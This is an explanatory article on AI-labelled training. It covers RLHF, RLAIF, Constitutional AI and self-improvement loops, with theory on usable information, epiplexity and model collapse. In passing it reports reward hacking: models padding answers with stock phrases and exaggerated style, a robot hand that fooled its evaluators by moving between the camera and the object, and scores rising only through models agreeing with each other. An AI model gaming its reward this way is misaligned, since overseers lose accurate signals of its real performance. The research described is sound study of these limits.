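# Can AI feedback take models beyond human supervision? The limits of AI-labelled training

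## What is AI feedback, and what would going beyond human supervision mean?

AI feedback is the use of a model's labels, preferences, critiques or scores to train that model or another one. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, adopted it in the early 2020s to replace some of the judgements they had been paying people to make. It is used in the later stages of training.

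### Training on human judgements

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models acquire language patterns, factual knowledge and reasoning ability at this stage.

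A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of prompts, each with a good answer written by a person. These answers are expensive, and for qualities like tone or caution there is no single correct answer. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and a preference label records which one they prefer. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of judgements by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer, and the label records that choice without the reason for it.

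Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns labels of this kind into training. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break the procedure into three steps. First the developer samples answers from the model and collects people's judgements of them. Next the developer fits a reward model, usually a language model whose output layer has given way to one that produces a single number, the reward. The standard assumption is that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

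P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned starting point, because the reward model only estimates what people like and hard optimisation finds the answers it overrates. Liu and colleagues describe the symptoms of this "reward hacking" as repetitive, long-winded or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but that people dislike.

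No person looks at the answers during that last step. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) observe in *Constitutional AI* that RLHF is already a step towards automated supervision, in the sense that a model assigns the rewards. People supply the labels used to train that reward model, typically tens of thousands of them.

### Replacing the rater

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure but replaces the human rater with a language model, called a judge.

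In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) prompt the judge with instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, a text with two candidate responses, and a closing cue for the verdict. They then take the probabilities that the judge assigns to the tokens "1" and "2" and rescale them to sum to one. A label of 0.6 against 0.4 records how close the call was as well as which candidate won. Judges, especially small ones, also favour candidates because of their position in the prompt, so the researchers run every pair in both orders and average the results. A reward model trained on these labels in effect learns to approximate the judge's preferences.

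Lee and colleagues also tried a version without a reward model, called "direct" RLAIF. A reward model becomes less reliable during training, as the language model's answers grow less like the ones used to fit the reward model. In direct RLAIF, the judge instead rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each.

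### Constitutional AI

The method began at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Bai and colleagues wanted a chatbot that would turn down harmful requests and explain why. Their earlier models had learned to dodge such requests because human raters had rewarded evasive answers. The researchers replaced the human labels for harm with a list of principles in plain English, which they called a constitution.

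Training starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so it complies with many harmful requests. The researchers give it a prompt that invites harm, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. They then ask it to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes a critique about privacy and the law. When they ask it to rewrite the answer accordingly, the new version advises against the hack. The researchers sampled four rounds of critique and revision for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Large models did about as well when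 they revised without a critique, so most of the improvement apparently came from the instruction to revise.

The second stage is RLAIF. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. The judge receives the conversation, both answers and a principle from a second set of 16, such as choosing the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for the two answers become the label. The researchers trained one reward model on these harmlessness labels together with human labels for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as before.

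When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities bunched near 0% and 100%, and the trained model drifted towards extreme responses. The researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which helped. Models trained for too long attached stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers, another case of reward hacking, this time with a reward based on an AI judge's choices.

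### What people still supply

Bai and colleagues say the method needs no human labels that identify harmful outputs. This claim is accurate but narrower than it may sound, as the quantities in their experiment show.

| Ingredient | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 32, in two sets of 16 | none |
| Prompts that invite harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Prompts that ask for help | 135,296 | none |
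| Further prompts for reinforcement learning | none | 965,442 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | none |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | none | 182,831 |
| Comparisons to evaluate the finished models | 18,409 | none |

The pretraining text and the judge's own training are human contributions that are hard to count. The principle about a wise and polite person does not define wisdom or politeness, so the judge's understanding of those words must come largely from what people have written. In the basic version, the judge was a pretrained model with a few prepared examples in its prompt. In the step-by-step version, it was the helpful RLHF model, which had already been trained using human preference labels. Although people had stopped labelling harm, their judgements still reached the new model through the judge.

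Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a longer replacement that explains its reasons in detail. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put it at over 35,000 tokens. Anthropic sought comments on it from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. Claude models now use the document to generate conversations in which it might matter, answers in line with it, and rankings of possible answers. All of these can be used to train later versions. Both stages of the 2022 method continue in recognisable form, though Anthropic gives no figures for how much of the training relies on them.

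AI developers still use human labels. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work for crowd workers, and says the training mix includes synthetic data from other models. According to Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), that mix holds more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including synthetic text and preference data. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training summary for a later Anthropic model. In its April 2026 account of GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists users, human trainers and researchers among its data sources and says it trains its models to reason by reinforcement learning. An inventory like the one above would be much harder to draw up for these models, because some of the human input now reaches them through the output of earlier models.

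### Three senses of "beyond"

The claim that AI feedback takes models beyond human supervision can mean several things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

Going beyond human supervision may mean training on more labels than people could write. Lee and colleagues estimate that labels from an AI judge cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. A developer who rewrites a principle can also have the whole dataset relabelled without hiring anyone. Every one of those labels might still be the one a careful person would have given.

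A bolder claim is that the judge's labels are more accurate than people's. Casper and colleagues count people's poor judgement of difficult tasks among the fundamental limits of RLHF, which better procedure within RLHF cannot fully remove. They cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. In another, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and an object instead of reaching for it. Whether AI judges do better has to be tested. Lee and colleagues score a judge by how often it agrees with the human label, which suits their aim of finding a substitute for the human rater. But this measure marks a judge down when it is right and the rater is wrong, so it cannot be used to show that a judge is better than people. That requires a standard of correctness independent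 of both the judge and the rater.

The strongest claim is that AI feedback can give a model knowledge or skill that neither its supervisors nor the original model had. Better labels alone do not show this. Suppose an AI judge rejects a wrong answer about drug interactions that a crowd worker would have accepted, because the judge's pretraining text included a pharmacology manual. The judge's label is better than the worker's, but it relies on knowledge the judge already had. If the judge and the model in training are the same system, such labels may only train the model to use what it already knew when it answers.

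Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, use this last sense when they ask how models can keep improving once they match their supervisors. But they define self-improvement broadly, as an automated loop that needs no continuing human annotation but may include teacher models and verifiers (anything that accepts or rejects an answer). This definition covers both a model that practises against a proof checker and a model that relies only on its own grades. Only the second is a closed loop, in which every signal comes from the model itself, with no fresh data or outside check. Success in a loop with an outside check is weak evidence that a closed loop would work.

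### Facts, skills and values

What the labels are about also matters, because a factual claim is true or false regardless of what a judge prefers. For example, Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so without newer information it can only guess whether an answer about an appointment in June 2026 is correct.

A skill is something a model does more or less reliably, such as writing a working program or solving an equation. A computer can often check the result. Liu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a test or an external tool returns a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for a wrong one. These scores are much less noisy than human preferences, but correct answers to hard problems may be so rare that the model seldom earns a reward.

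Values concern what an answer should be like, such as how cautious or blunt it is and how willing to take sides, and people can change that standard. Bai and colleagues had once asked raters only for the more harmless of two answers, which probably produced much of the data favouring evasive answers. When they tested Constitutional AI, they told raters that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that engaged with the question and explained its objection. Models that dodged questions probably scored lower because of this change, although nobody had discovered a new fact about harm. It is not obvious what "more accurate than people" would mean here. A judge might apply a principle more consistently than tired raters do, but people chose the principle.

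One preference label can combine all of these. The answer that named Ramaphosa was factually better, but it also included a caveat that some readers would welcome and others would consider padding. The label given to a reward model does not indicate whether the fact or the caveat led to the preference.

Suppose people supply the pretraining text, the principles and the training of a first judge, and then stop labelling. Can the labels that models produce afterwards lead to facts, skills or value judgements that were not in that starting material, or can they only bring out what it contained, perhaps losing some of it? Bai and colleagues are hopeful about automated supervision only if the supervisor's capability grows in proportion to that of the model it supervises, and the supervisor stays aligned with people's goals. In a closed loop, the supervisor and the supervised model are the same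 system. The central question is whether that system can become a better supervisor through its own labels, or whether improvement requires an outside signal, with information about the task that the model and its training data lack.

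## Can computation create knowledge that the data did not show?

One argument against closed loops is that a model cannot learn anything new from signals it produces itself. The argument relies on the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase the Shannon information it carries about its source, which is the amount by which the data reduce uncertainty about that source. The main theoretical reply is that this theorem does not account for the computation needed to reach a conclusion. A conclusion may follow from information a model already has and still be unavailable to it until something derives it. The usual example is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that reached superhuman strength at chess without seeing any human games.

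### Where AlphaZero's chess came from

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that starts with the rules of chess and a neural network with random weights. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The program plays both sides, and before each move it searches possible continuations, favouring moves that it has seldom tried, that the network rates as probable, and that lead to positions with a high estimated value. The search produces new probabilities for the next move, using far more computation than the network used to produce the original ones.

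When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then moves the network's estimate v towards the actual result z, and its move probabilities p towards the search probabilities π, by minimising

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a penalty on large weights. The updated network guides the search in the next games, and so on.

After four hours of training on more than 5,000 specialised chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess world champion. The fully trained version won 28 games of a 100-game match, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero also arrived at each of the 12 most common human openings during self-play.

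The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training procedure is a short program, yet the network has tens of millions of weights. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, 2026) ask where the information in those weights came from, and point out that the standard measures lead to an odd result.

Shannon entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the outcome of a random process is. A deterministic calculation on a known input has only one possible outcome, so its entropy is zero. Self-play uses random numbers, but computers normally generate these from a short seed with a fixed formula, so the finished weights cannot be more uncertain than the seed. Kolmogorov complexity measures a single object, such as a file, by the length of the shortest program that prints it. The rules, the training procedure and the seed together make up a short program that prints AlphaZero's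 weights. The thousands of chip-hours this program takes to run do not affect the measure. By both measures, the weights contain almost no information.

That verdict would be right for someone with unlimited computing power, who could find the best move in any position by running a short program that checks every continuation to the end of the game. Nobody can run that program for chess, so for us the weights contain much that the rulebook does not show, such as which openings are sound and how much a piece is worth in a given position.

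### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed a measure of information that takes the observer's limits into account. Its example is a set of intercepted messages in a cipher that could be broken with enough computing. By Shannon's measure, the encrypted messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted ones, even though an analyst who cannot break the cipher can use only the decrypted ones.

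They first fix a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use. The remaining uncertainty about Y given X, written H_V(Y|X), is the lowest average surprise, −log f[x](y), that any predictor f in V achieves. The usable information that X carries about Y is the reduction in that uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Suppose an encrypted message orders either an attack or a retreat, and the analyst considers both equally likely. The analyst has one bit of uncertainty, and seeing the encrypted message does not reduce it, so the message carries no usable information. Once decrypted, the message removes that uncertainty and so carries one bit. Decryption has created usable information without adding anything from outside.

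Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to training datasets, more cautiously says that processing makes existing information more usable but creates none, so the inequality stands. Both accept that the theorem holds for Shannon information and that the corresponding statement about usable information is false. They disagree about whether to call the result new. A person who has the encrypted message does not know the plan in any practical sense, so "new to this observer" seems a fair description, as long as nobody takes it to mean "new to the world".

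### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Usable information measures how well an observer can predict something, but not how much the observer had to learn to do so. Its only limit on the observer is the family V of predictors the observer may use, and V may contain an excellent predictor that no practical training run would find. Finzi and colleagues address both points by splitting the information in a dataset into a part that an observer can learn and a part that looks random to it.

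They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. Among these, they take the one that gives the shortest total description:

P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of further bits needed to record the data given the program's predictions. The length of the best program, |P*|, is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") of the data. The remaining bits, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], are the data's time-bounded entropy.

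A long run of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than one that gives heads and tails equal odds. The string 010101… has little of either. Ordinary prose has both, because a program needs a lot of structure to predict it well and even then cannot predict every word.

Under these definitions, a deterministic process can create information for any observer with limited time. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. The string has the same Shannon entropy as the seed, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is close to its full length. Their proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The information created this way is unlearnable, and they prove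 less about learnable structure. Under the same assumption, they show that data exist whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, which they call "a very modest amount". The evidence that computation can create a lot of learnable structure is therefore mainly experimental.

Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate both quantities by training neural networks. The simpler method records the network's surprise at each new piece of data before training on it, subtracts the surprise of the finished network at the same piece, and adds up the differences:

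epiplexity ≈ Σ [log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_final(Z_i)]

On a graph of training loss, this is the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss never falls, the network has learned nothing. If it drops at once and then stays flat, there was little to learn. A long, slow decline gives a high estimate. The remaining loss on fresh data gives the time-bounded entropy.

This method is a heuristic. A more rigorous method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the gap between their predictions at each step. The total is the length of a code that is enough to rebuild the student. The rigorous method takes two to ten times as long. The heuristic typically gives an estimate several times larger, but the two methods usually rank datasets in a similar order, so the heuristic's comparisons between datasets are more reliable than its absolute numbers.

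### Three rules with very different results

The clearest experiment uses cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Only 256 such rules exist, so eight bits can specify one. For three of these rules, Finzi and colleagues trained networks of many sizes to predict, from a row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later.

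| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | falls quickly, then levels off | low | low |
| 30 | chaotic | makes no progress | high | low |
| 54 | complex but partly predictable | keeps falling slowly | medium | high |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps only shift the row sideways. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks could not predict the result. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and a network can learn about these patterns even if it cannot carry out all 48 steps. The three programs are equally short and take the same time to run. Computation can therefore create structure that a network can learn, but more computation does not guarantee such structure.

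In a further test with rule 54, the researchers compared networks that predicted a distant row directly with networks that wrote out the intermediate rows first. At modest compute budgets the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity grew as they apparently picked up more of the travelling patterns. Above a certain budget the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to run the simple rule. The patterns had been a substitute for computing power, much as AlphaZero's weights store the results of searches that would take far too long to repeat at every move.

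The same reasoning applies to text. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A model that can predict the murderer's name near the end of a detective story must have worked it out from the evidence, even though the author may have chosen the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards. To test the idea, the researchers hid up to five cells of the starting row from a network that had to predict the result of rule 30 after four steps. The network learned to infer as much about the hidden cells as the visible output allowed. The program that generated the data did not contain this skill. The compute needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. On this evidence, a model trained on human writing could acquire abilities that the writers did not use, although the experiment used automata with 32 cells, which are much simpler than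 literature.

### When the model is its own data source

These results need care when the training data come from the model being trained. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, describes a simulator that teaches a risk model about financial crises. The simulator is deterministic, but the risk model receives only its output and has to learn the regularities from that. If the risk model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the output can collapse.

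A language model that trains on its own answers starts with the equivalent of the code, because its weights generated those answers. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make the same point without using epiplexity in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They argue that a successor trained only to reproduce its predecessor's distribution will be identical to it if training works perfectly. AlphaZero avoids this by training on moves revised through search and on results scored by the rules, rather than on its network's raw guesses. A language model might do something comparable by reasoning at length about a problem and then learning to give the conclusion directly. This saves computation later, but it improves the model only if the long reasoning was right more often than the quick answer.

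### Deducible and contingent knowledge

Even a perfect reasoner is limited by its premises. Suppose a model receives the same training data in two worlds. A town council moves its next meeting to the 9th in one world and to the 16th in the other, and nothing in the data bears on the change. With the same weights and random seed, the model gives the same answer in both worlds however long it reasons, so it is wrong in at least one of them. The argument does not apply to theorems, because the same axioms have the same consequences in every world. Mathematicians can therefore derive new results without receiving new information, and a model could too.

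A single subject can include both facts that a model can deduce and facts that someone has to observe. The date of a solar eclipse follows from the laws of motion and past measurements of the Moon's orbit, so a model that has these could calculate a date that nobody had written down. A patient's blood pressure this morning has to be measured. A model may predict a person's preferences well from what similar people have said, but somebody has to ask the person to find out where they differ. Skills like proving theorems and playing chess rely mostly on deduction, which is why the impressive examples of learning without data come from such skills.

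*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives epiplexity two separate definitions. The first is the Shannon information that a system's internal state carries about which environment it is in. The second is the compute-bounded structure that Finzi and colleagues measure. More computation on the same observations can increase the second, but the data processing inequality still caps the first. Zenil and colleagues likewise hold that limited resources determine how much of the available information a system can access, and that no amount of processing adds information about an outside variable.

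Finzi and colleagues raise the possibility that if a large enough computer could simulate the processes that produce natural data, synthetic data could in principle replace all of it. They accept that the computation is probably beyond any physical observer. The simulation would also need starting conditions, and which conditions describe our world is another contingent fact. Smaller simulations are useful but have the same limit. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes how simulations turn structure that is implicit in a theory into a form physicists can use, but somebody still has to compare the theory with a detector's readings.

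High epiplexity also does not guarantee that what a model has learned will be useful. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final board placed first. Putting the board first gave higher epiplexity, presumably because the network had to work out how the position had arisen. After further training on specific tasks, both groups did equally well at chess puzzles, but the board-first networks were much better at judging which side had the better position. The researchers stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure learned, regardless of its content.

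It also does not distinguish true structure from false. If DeepMind had made a mistake in the rule for castling, AlphaZero would presumably have accumulated about as much structure, but it would have mastered a variant of chess instead of the real game. What AlphaZero learns is specific to the rules it trained on. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero's general method worked for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

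### What a closed system needs

AlphaZero had a cheap and infallible way to score its games. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks what a system without access to the outside world would need in order to keep improving at any chosen ability. The paper argues from principles and reports no experiments. Schaul pictures an agent learning inside a sealed system, with an observer outside who judges whether its performance is getting better, and gives three conditions:

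- **Feedback.** The agent must receive feedback that is informative, meaning not too rare, noisy or late, and aligned with what the observer wants.
- **Coverage.** The agent generates its own experience, so that experience must continue to include everything the observer cares about. Good feedback is not enough here, because it cannot reward an answer that the agent never tries.
- **Scale.** The agent needs enough capacity, memory and computation. Schaul treats this as a temporary obstacle, on the assumption that computing power keeps growing.

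If all three hold, Schaul thinks such a system could go vastly beyond its initial knowledge. The difficulty is with feedback, because a sealed system receives no judgements from the observer and the agent has to learn from a stand-in, such as a reward function or a critic. Reinforcement learning can correct behaviour that scores badly but not errors in the scoring itself, so if the stand-in departs from the observer's intent, the agent will learn to do whatever the stand-in scores highly.

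Schaul finds that none of the current ways of training language models is sufficient. Next-token prediction is grounded in real text, but it is only loosely related to what people want from a model and gives no guidance beyond that text. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but collecting them requires input from outside the system. A reward model fitted to those preferences can run inside a closed system, but it is open to reward hacking. General-purpose AI feedback is also exploitable, especially once the inputs shift. Zenil and colleagues describe a possible failure in which one family of models supplies the proposals, targets and judgements, so rising scores may show only that the models' outputs have become more consistent with each other.

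Schaul's example of success is a system that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The agent earns a point each time a proof checker accepts a new proof of a statement from a given collection. It also invents intermediate results and builds on them. Schaul calls this system closed because nothing enters it after the start, but the proof checker is an outside check on the agent. Schaul acknowledges that verifiable mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem. A code executor provides a similar check for a model that sets itself programming exercises.

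This example still depends on human supervision. People wrote the axioms and the checker, chose the collection of statements, and decided that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving. What an observer wants is a contingent fact, like the date of the council meeting, and an agent cannot derive it from the axioms. People can state what they want in chess or formal proof once, in full, before training starts, but nobody knows how to write such a rule for honest advice or a fair summary. Somebody therefore has to keep checking whether the substitute for that rule still rewards the right things.

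As a remedy, Schaul proposes having the agent play many narrow "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with rules and a scoring function written in code. It is easier to design a reliable score for one small game than for good answers in general. A "meta-critic" would then judge which games were worth playing, which requires less precision than judging every answer, but it too must be aligned with the observer. Schaul leaves open whether measures such as the agent's rate of learning could replace the meta-critic when the agent also invents the games. He expects that people who build a superintelligent system would keep checking it and intervene during training, at which point it would no longer be closed.

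## What is lost when each model trains on the last one's output?

Schaul's coverage condition requires a closed system to keep generating everything that matters to the outside observer. A series of language models, each trained on the previous one's output, tends to violate this condition because rare material disappears first and later models have nothing to recover it from. Researchers call this decline model collapse, and the best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The data processing inequality implies that such a series cannot gain Shannon information about the original data, and researchers study how much it loses and how fast.

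### Early and late collapse

In the basic setup, people write the first dataset. A model trains on it and generates a second dataset of the same size, a second model trains on that one, and so on. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages. In early collapse, the models lose information about the improbable events in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, they converge on a distribution that hardly resembles the original and often has much less variety.

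They trace the decline to three sources of error. The main one is sampling, because a finite dataset can leave out things the previous model rarely produces. The second is that a model may be unable to represent its data, however much there is. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks gives high probability to the gap between them. On its own, this error occurs only once here, since the next model can copy a single bell curve perfectly. The third is bias in the learning procedure, which can make training settle on the wrong distribution even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

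Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real text brought perplexity down from 115 to 34. The researchers then cut this text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the 64 tokens that followed each block, and trained the next model on this generated text.

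Repeating this without any of the original text worsened perplexity by between 20 and 28 points. In a second version, which kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance degraded only slightly. That version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the 10%.

Later models wrote more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also wrote things that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but relevant paragraph on architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. When the researchers penalised repetition, perplexity doubled. They had generated all this text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations and so discards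 unusual ones. This probably made the loss faster than it would have been with ordinary sampling.

### A fact found in one text in a thousand

Suppose one in every 1,000 texts mentions the year in which a certain bridge opened. A model learns these proportions exactly and generates 1,000 texts for its successor. Each text has a 0.999 chance of leaving the year out, so the chance that all of them do is

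(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

The same calculation gives about 1 in 23,000 for a fact found in one text in 100, and 90% for a fact found in one text in 10,000.

If the year is missing from one model's output, the next model has no evidence for it. A real language model gives every string of text some small probability, so it might still produce the right year, but only as one guess among many. Nothing in a closed loop distinguishes that guess from the wrong ones. That would take outside evidence, such as an old newspaper or the plaque on the bridge.

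The fact might also turn up two or three times by chance, and the successor would then mention it too often. Across many such series, the average stays at one text in 1,000. Yet the fact is missing from about 53% of them after two generations and about 84% after ten, while the remaining series mention it more and more. Shumailov and colleagues show that if every model exactly reproduces the proportions in its sample, the series eventually arrives at a dataset that repeats a single item. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so the fact has a 999 in 1,000 chance of disappearing for good.

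For large datasets, total collapse is a very long way off. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the expected number of generations before it happens is proportional to the dataset's size times its entropy. Taking this simple model at face value, they estimate that people could train trillions of models on internet-scale data before noticing the onset of collapse.

The first losses happen much sooner. A larger sample is more likely to include any particular fact, but a larger collection also contains rarer facts. In a sample of a trillion texts, a fact that appears in one in a trillion texts still has a 37% chance of being absent.

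### A bell curve copied a hundred times

Variety can also shrink gradually, without any one item vanishing. Suppose a model estimates the two parameters of a Gaussian, or bell curve, which are its mean and variance, from 100 samples. The next model then trains on 100 new samples drawn from the estimated curve.

Maximum likelihood, the standard method, chooses the parameters that make the sample most probable. Its variance estimate is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because that mean lies in the middle of the sample, the distances come out slightly too small, and the estimate is on average 99/100 of the true variance. After 100 generations, the average variance is

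(1 − 1/100)^100 ≈ 0.37

of the original.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects this bias, so the average variance no longer falls. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance of a series still goes to zero with probability one. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a factor of 0.8 followed by one of 1.2 leaves 96% of it. Most series therefore shrink, while a few grow enough to keep the average constant. After 100 generations, a typical series keeps about 36% of its variance with the correction and about 13% without it.

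*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that we should worry about what happens in a typical series of models. A developer trains only one series, so an average over many hypothetical series gives little guidance.

### Replacing data or adding to it

In both examples, each generation's data replaces all the data that came before, whereas on the web, old pages mostly remain when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations by training series of small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In the replacing version, each new model trained only on stories generated by its predecessor. In the accumulating version, it also trained on the original stories and all those generated since.

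The results below measure how poorly, on average, a model with 9 million parameters predicts held-out stories from the original set, so lower is better.

| Training data | First model | Fourth model | Tenth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating | 1.82 | 1.74 | not reported |
| Replacing | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Replacing, with a dataset that grows as fast as the accumulating one | 1.82 | 2.18 | not reported |
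| Replacing, with cautious sampling | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |

The third row shows that the quantity of data explains only part of the difference. Cautious sampling, which uses a low temperature to make the model favour its most probable words, made the decline much steeper. Models with up to 126 million parameters followed the same pattern. The slight improvement in the accumulating version may have come from longer training, since those models had more text to process.

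GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in TinyStories, but keeping those original stories in the collection still protected the models trained on them. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends this conclusion to networks of models that learn from one another. In such a network, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data come from a stable source. Collapse spreads from models without such a source to the models that learn from them.

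Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model, in which the truth is y = x·w* plus noise. There are d inputs, and each generation contributes T data points whose noise has variance σ². When the first model estimates w* by least squares, the expected squared error is

c = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

The noise in the first batch causes an error e₁, so the first estimate is w₁ = w* + e₁. This model then labels the same inputs again, with fresh noise. A second model trained only on the new labels inherits e₁ and adds its own error e₂. The errors are independent and each has expected square c, so the expected squared error after n generations is nc.

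If data accumulate, the nth estimate is the average of the estimates that the n batches would give separately. The first n − 1 batches together give the previous estimate, w_(n−1). The newest batch, which the previous model labelled, gives w_(n−1) + e_n. The average is

w_n = [(n − 1)w_(n−1) + w_(n−1) + e_n] / n = w_(n−1) + e_n/n

Each new error therefore enters at 1/n of its size, and its square at 1/n². Adding up the squares gives

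c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < c × π²/6 ≈ 1.64c

because π²/6 is the sum of the infinite series. The researchers also work out the case in which each model trains on a larger and larger batch from its immediate predecessor. The error then grows with the logarithm of n, which is slow but has no upper limit.

| Expected squared error, as a multiple of c | 1 generation | 10 generations | 100 generations |
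|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Replacing with growing batches | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Accumulating | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

This is a strong argument against the prediction that models must become useless, but it doesn't support the hope that they will learn more. The error in the accumulating case never falls below c, so even a hundred rounds of synthetic labels bring the estimate no closer to w* than the first real batch did.

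The bound also depends on each generation adding the same amount of data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by other researchers in which quality fell even though the data accumulated. In that experiment, each generation apparently added twice as much synthetic data as the whole existing collection.

A test with pictures of faces complicates the result. When data were replaced, the image models ended up producing essentially one face. Accumulating data instead slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The same model could still reconstruct glasses or a hat from a photograph of someone wearing them, so it had kept the ability to represent these details but had stopped producing them unprompted. A successor trained only on its samples would have few chances to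 learn them.

### What counts as collapse

Whether those faces are a case of model collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in use across 28 papers. Three require the average error on real data to rise, whether catastrophically, without limit, or at all. Four concern the shape of the output: its variance shrinks, distinct groups merge, rare items disappear, or things appear that the real data never contained. The last is that extra data become less useful than they used to be.

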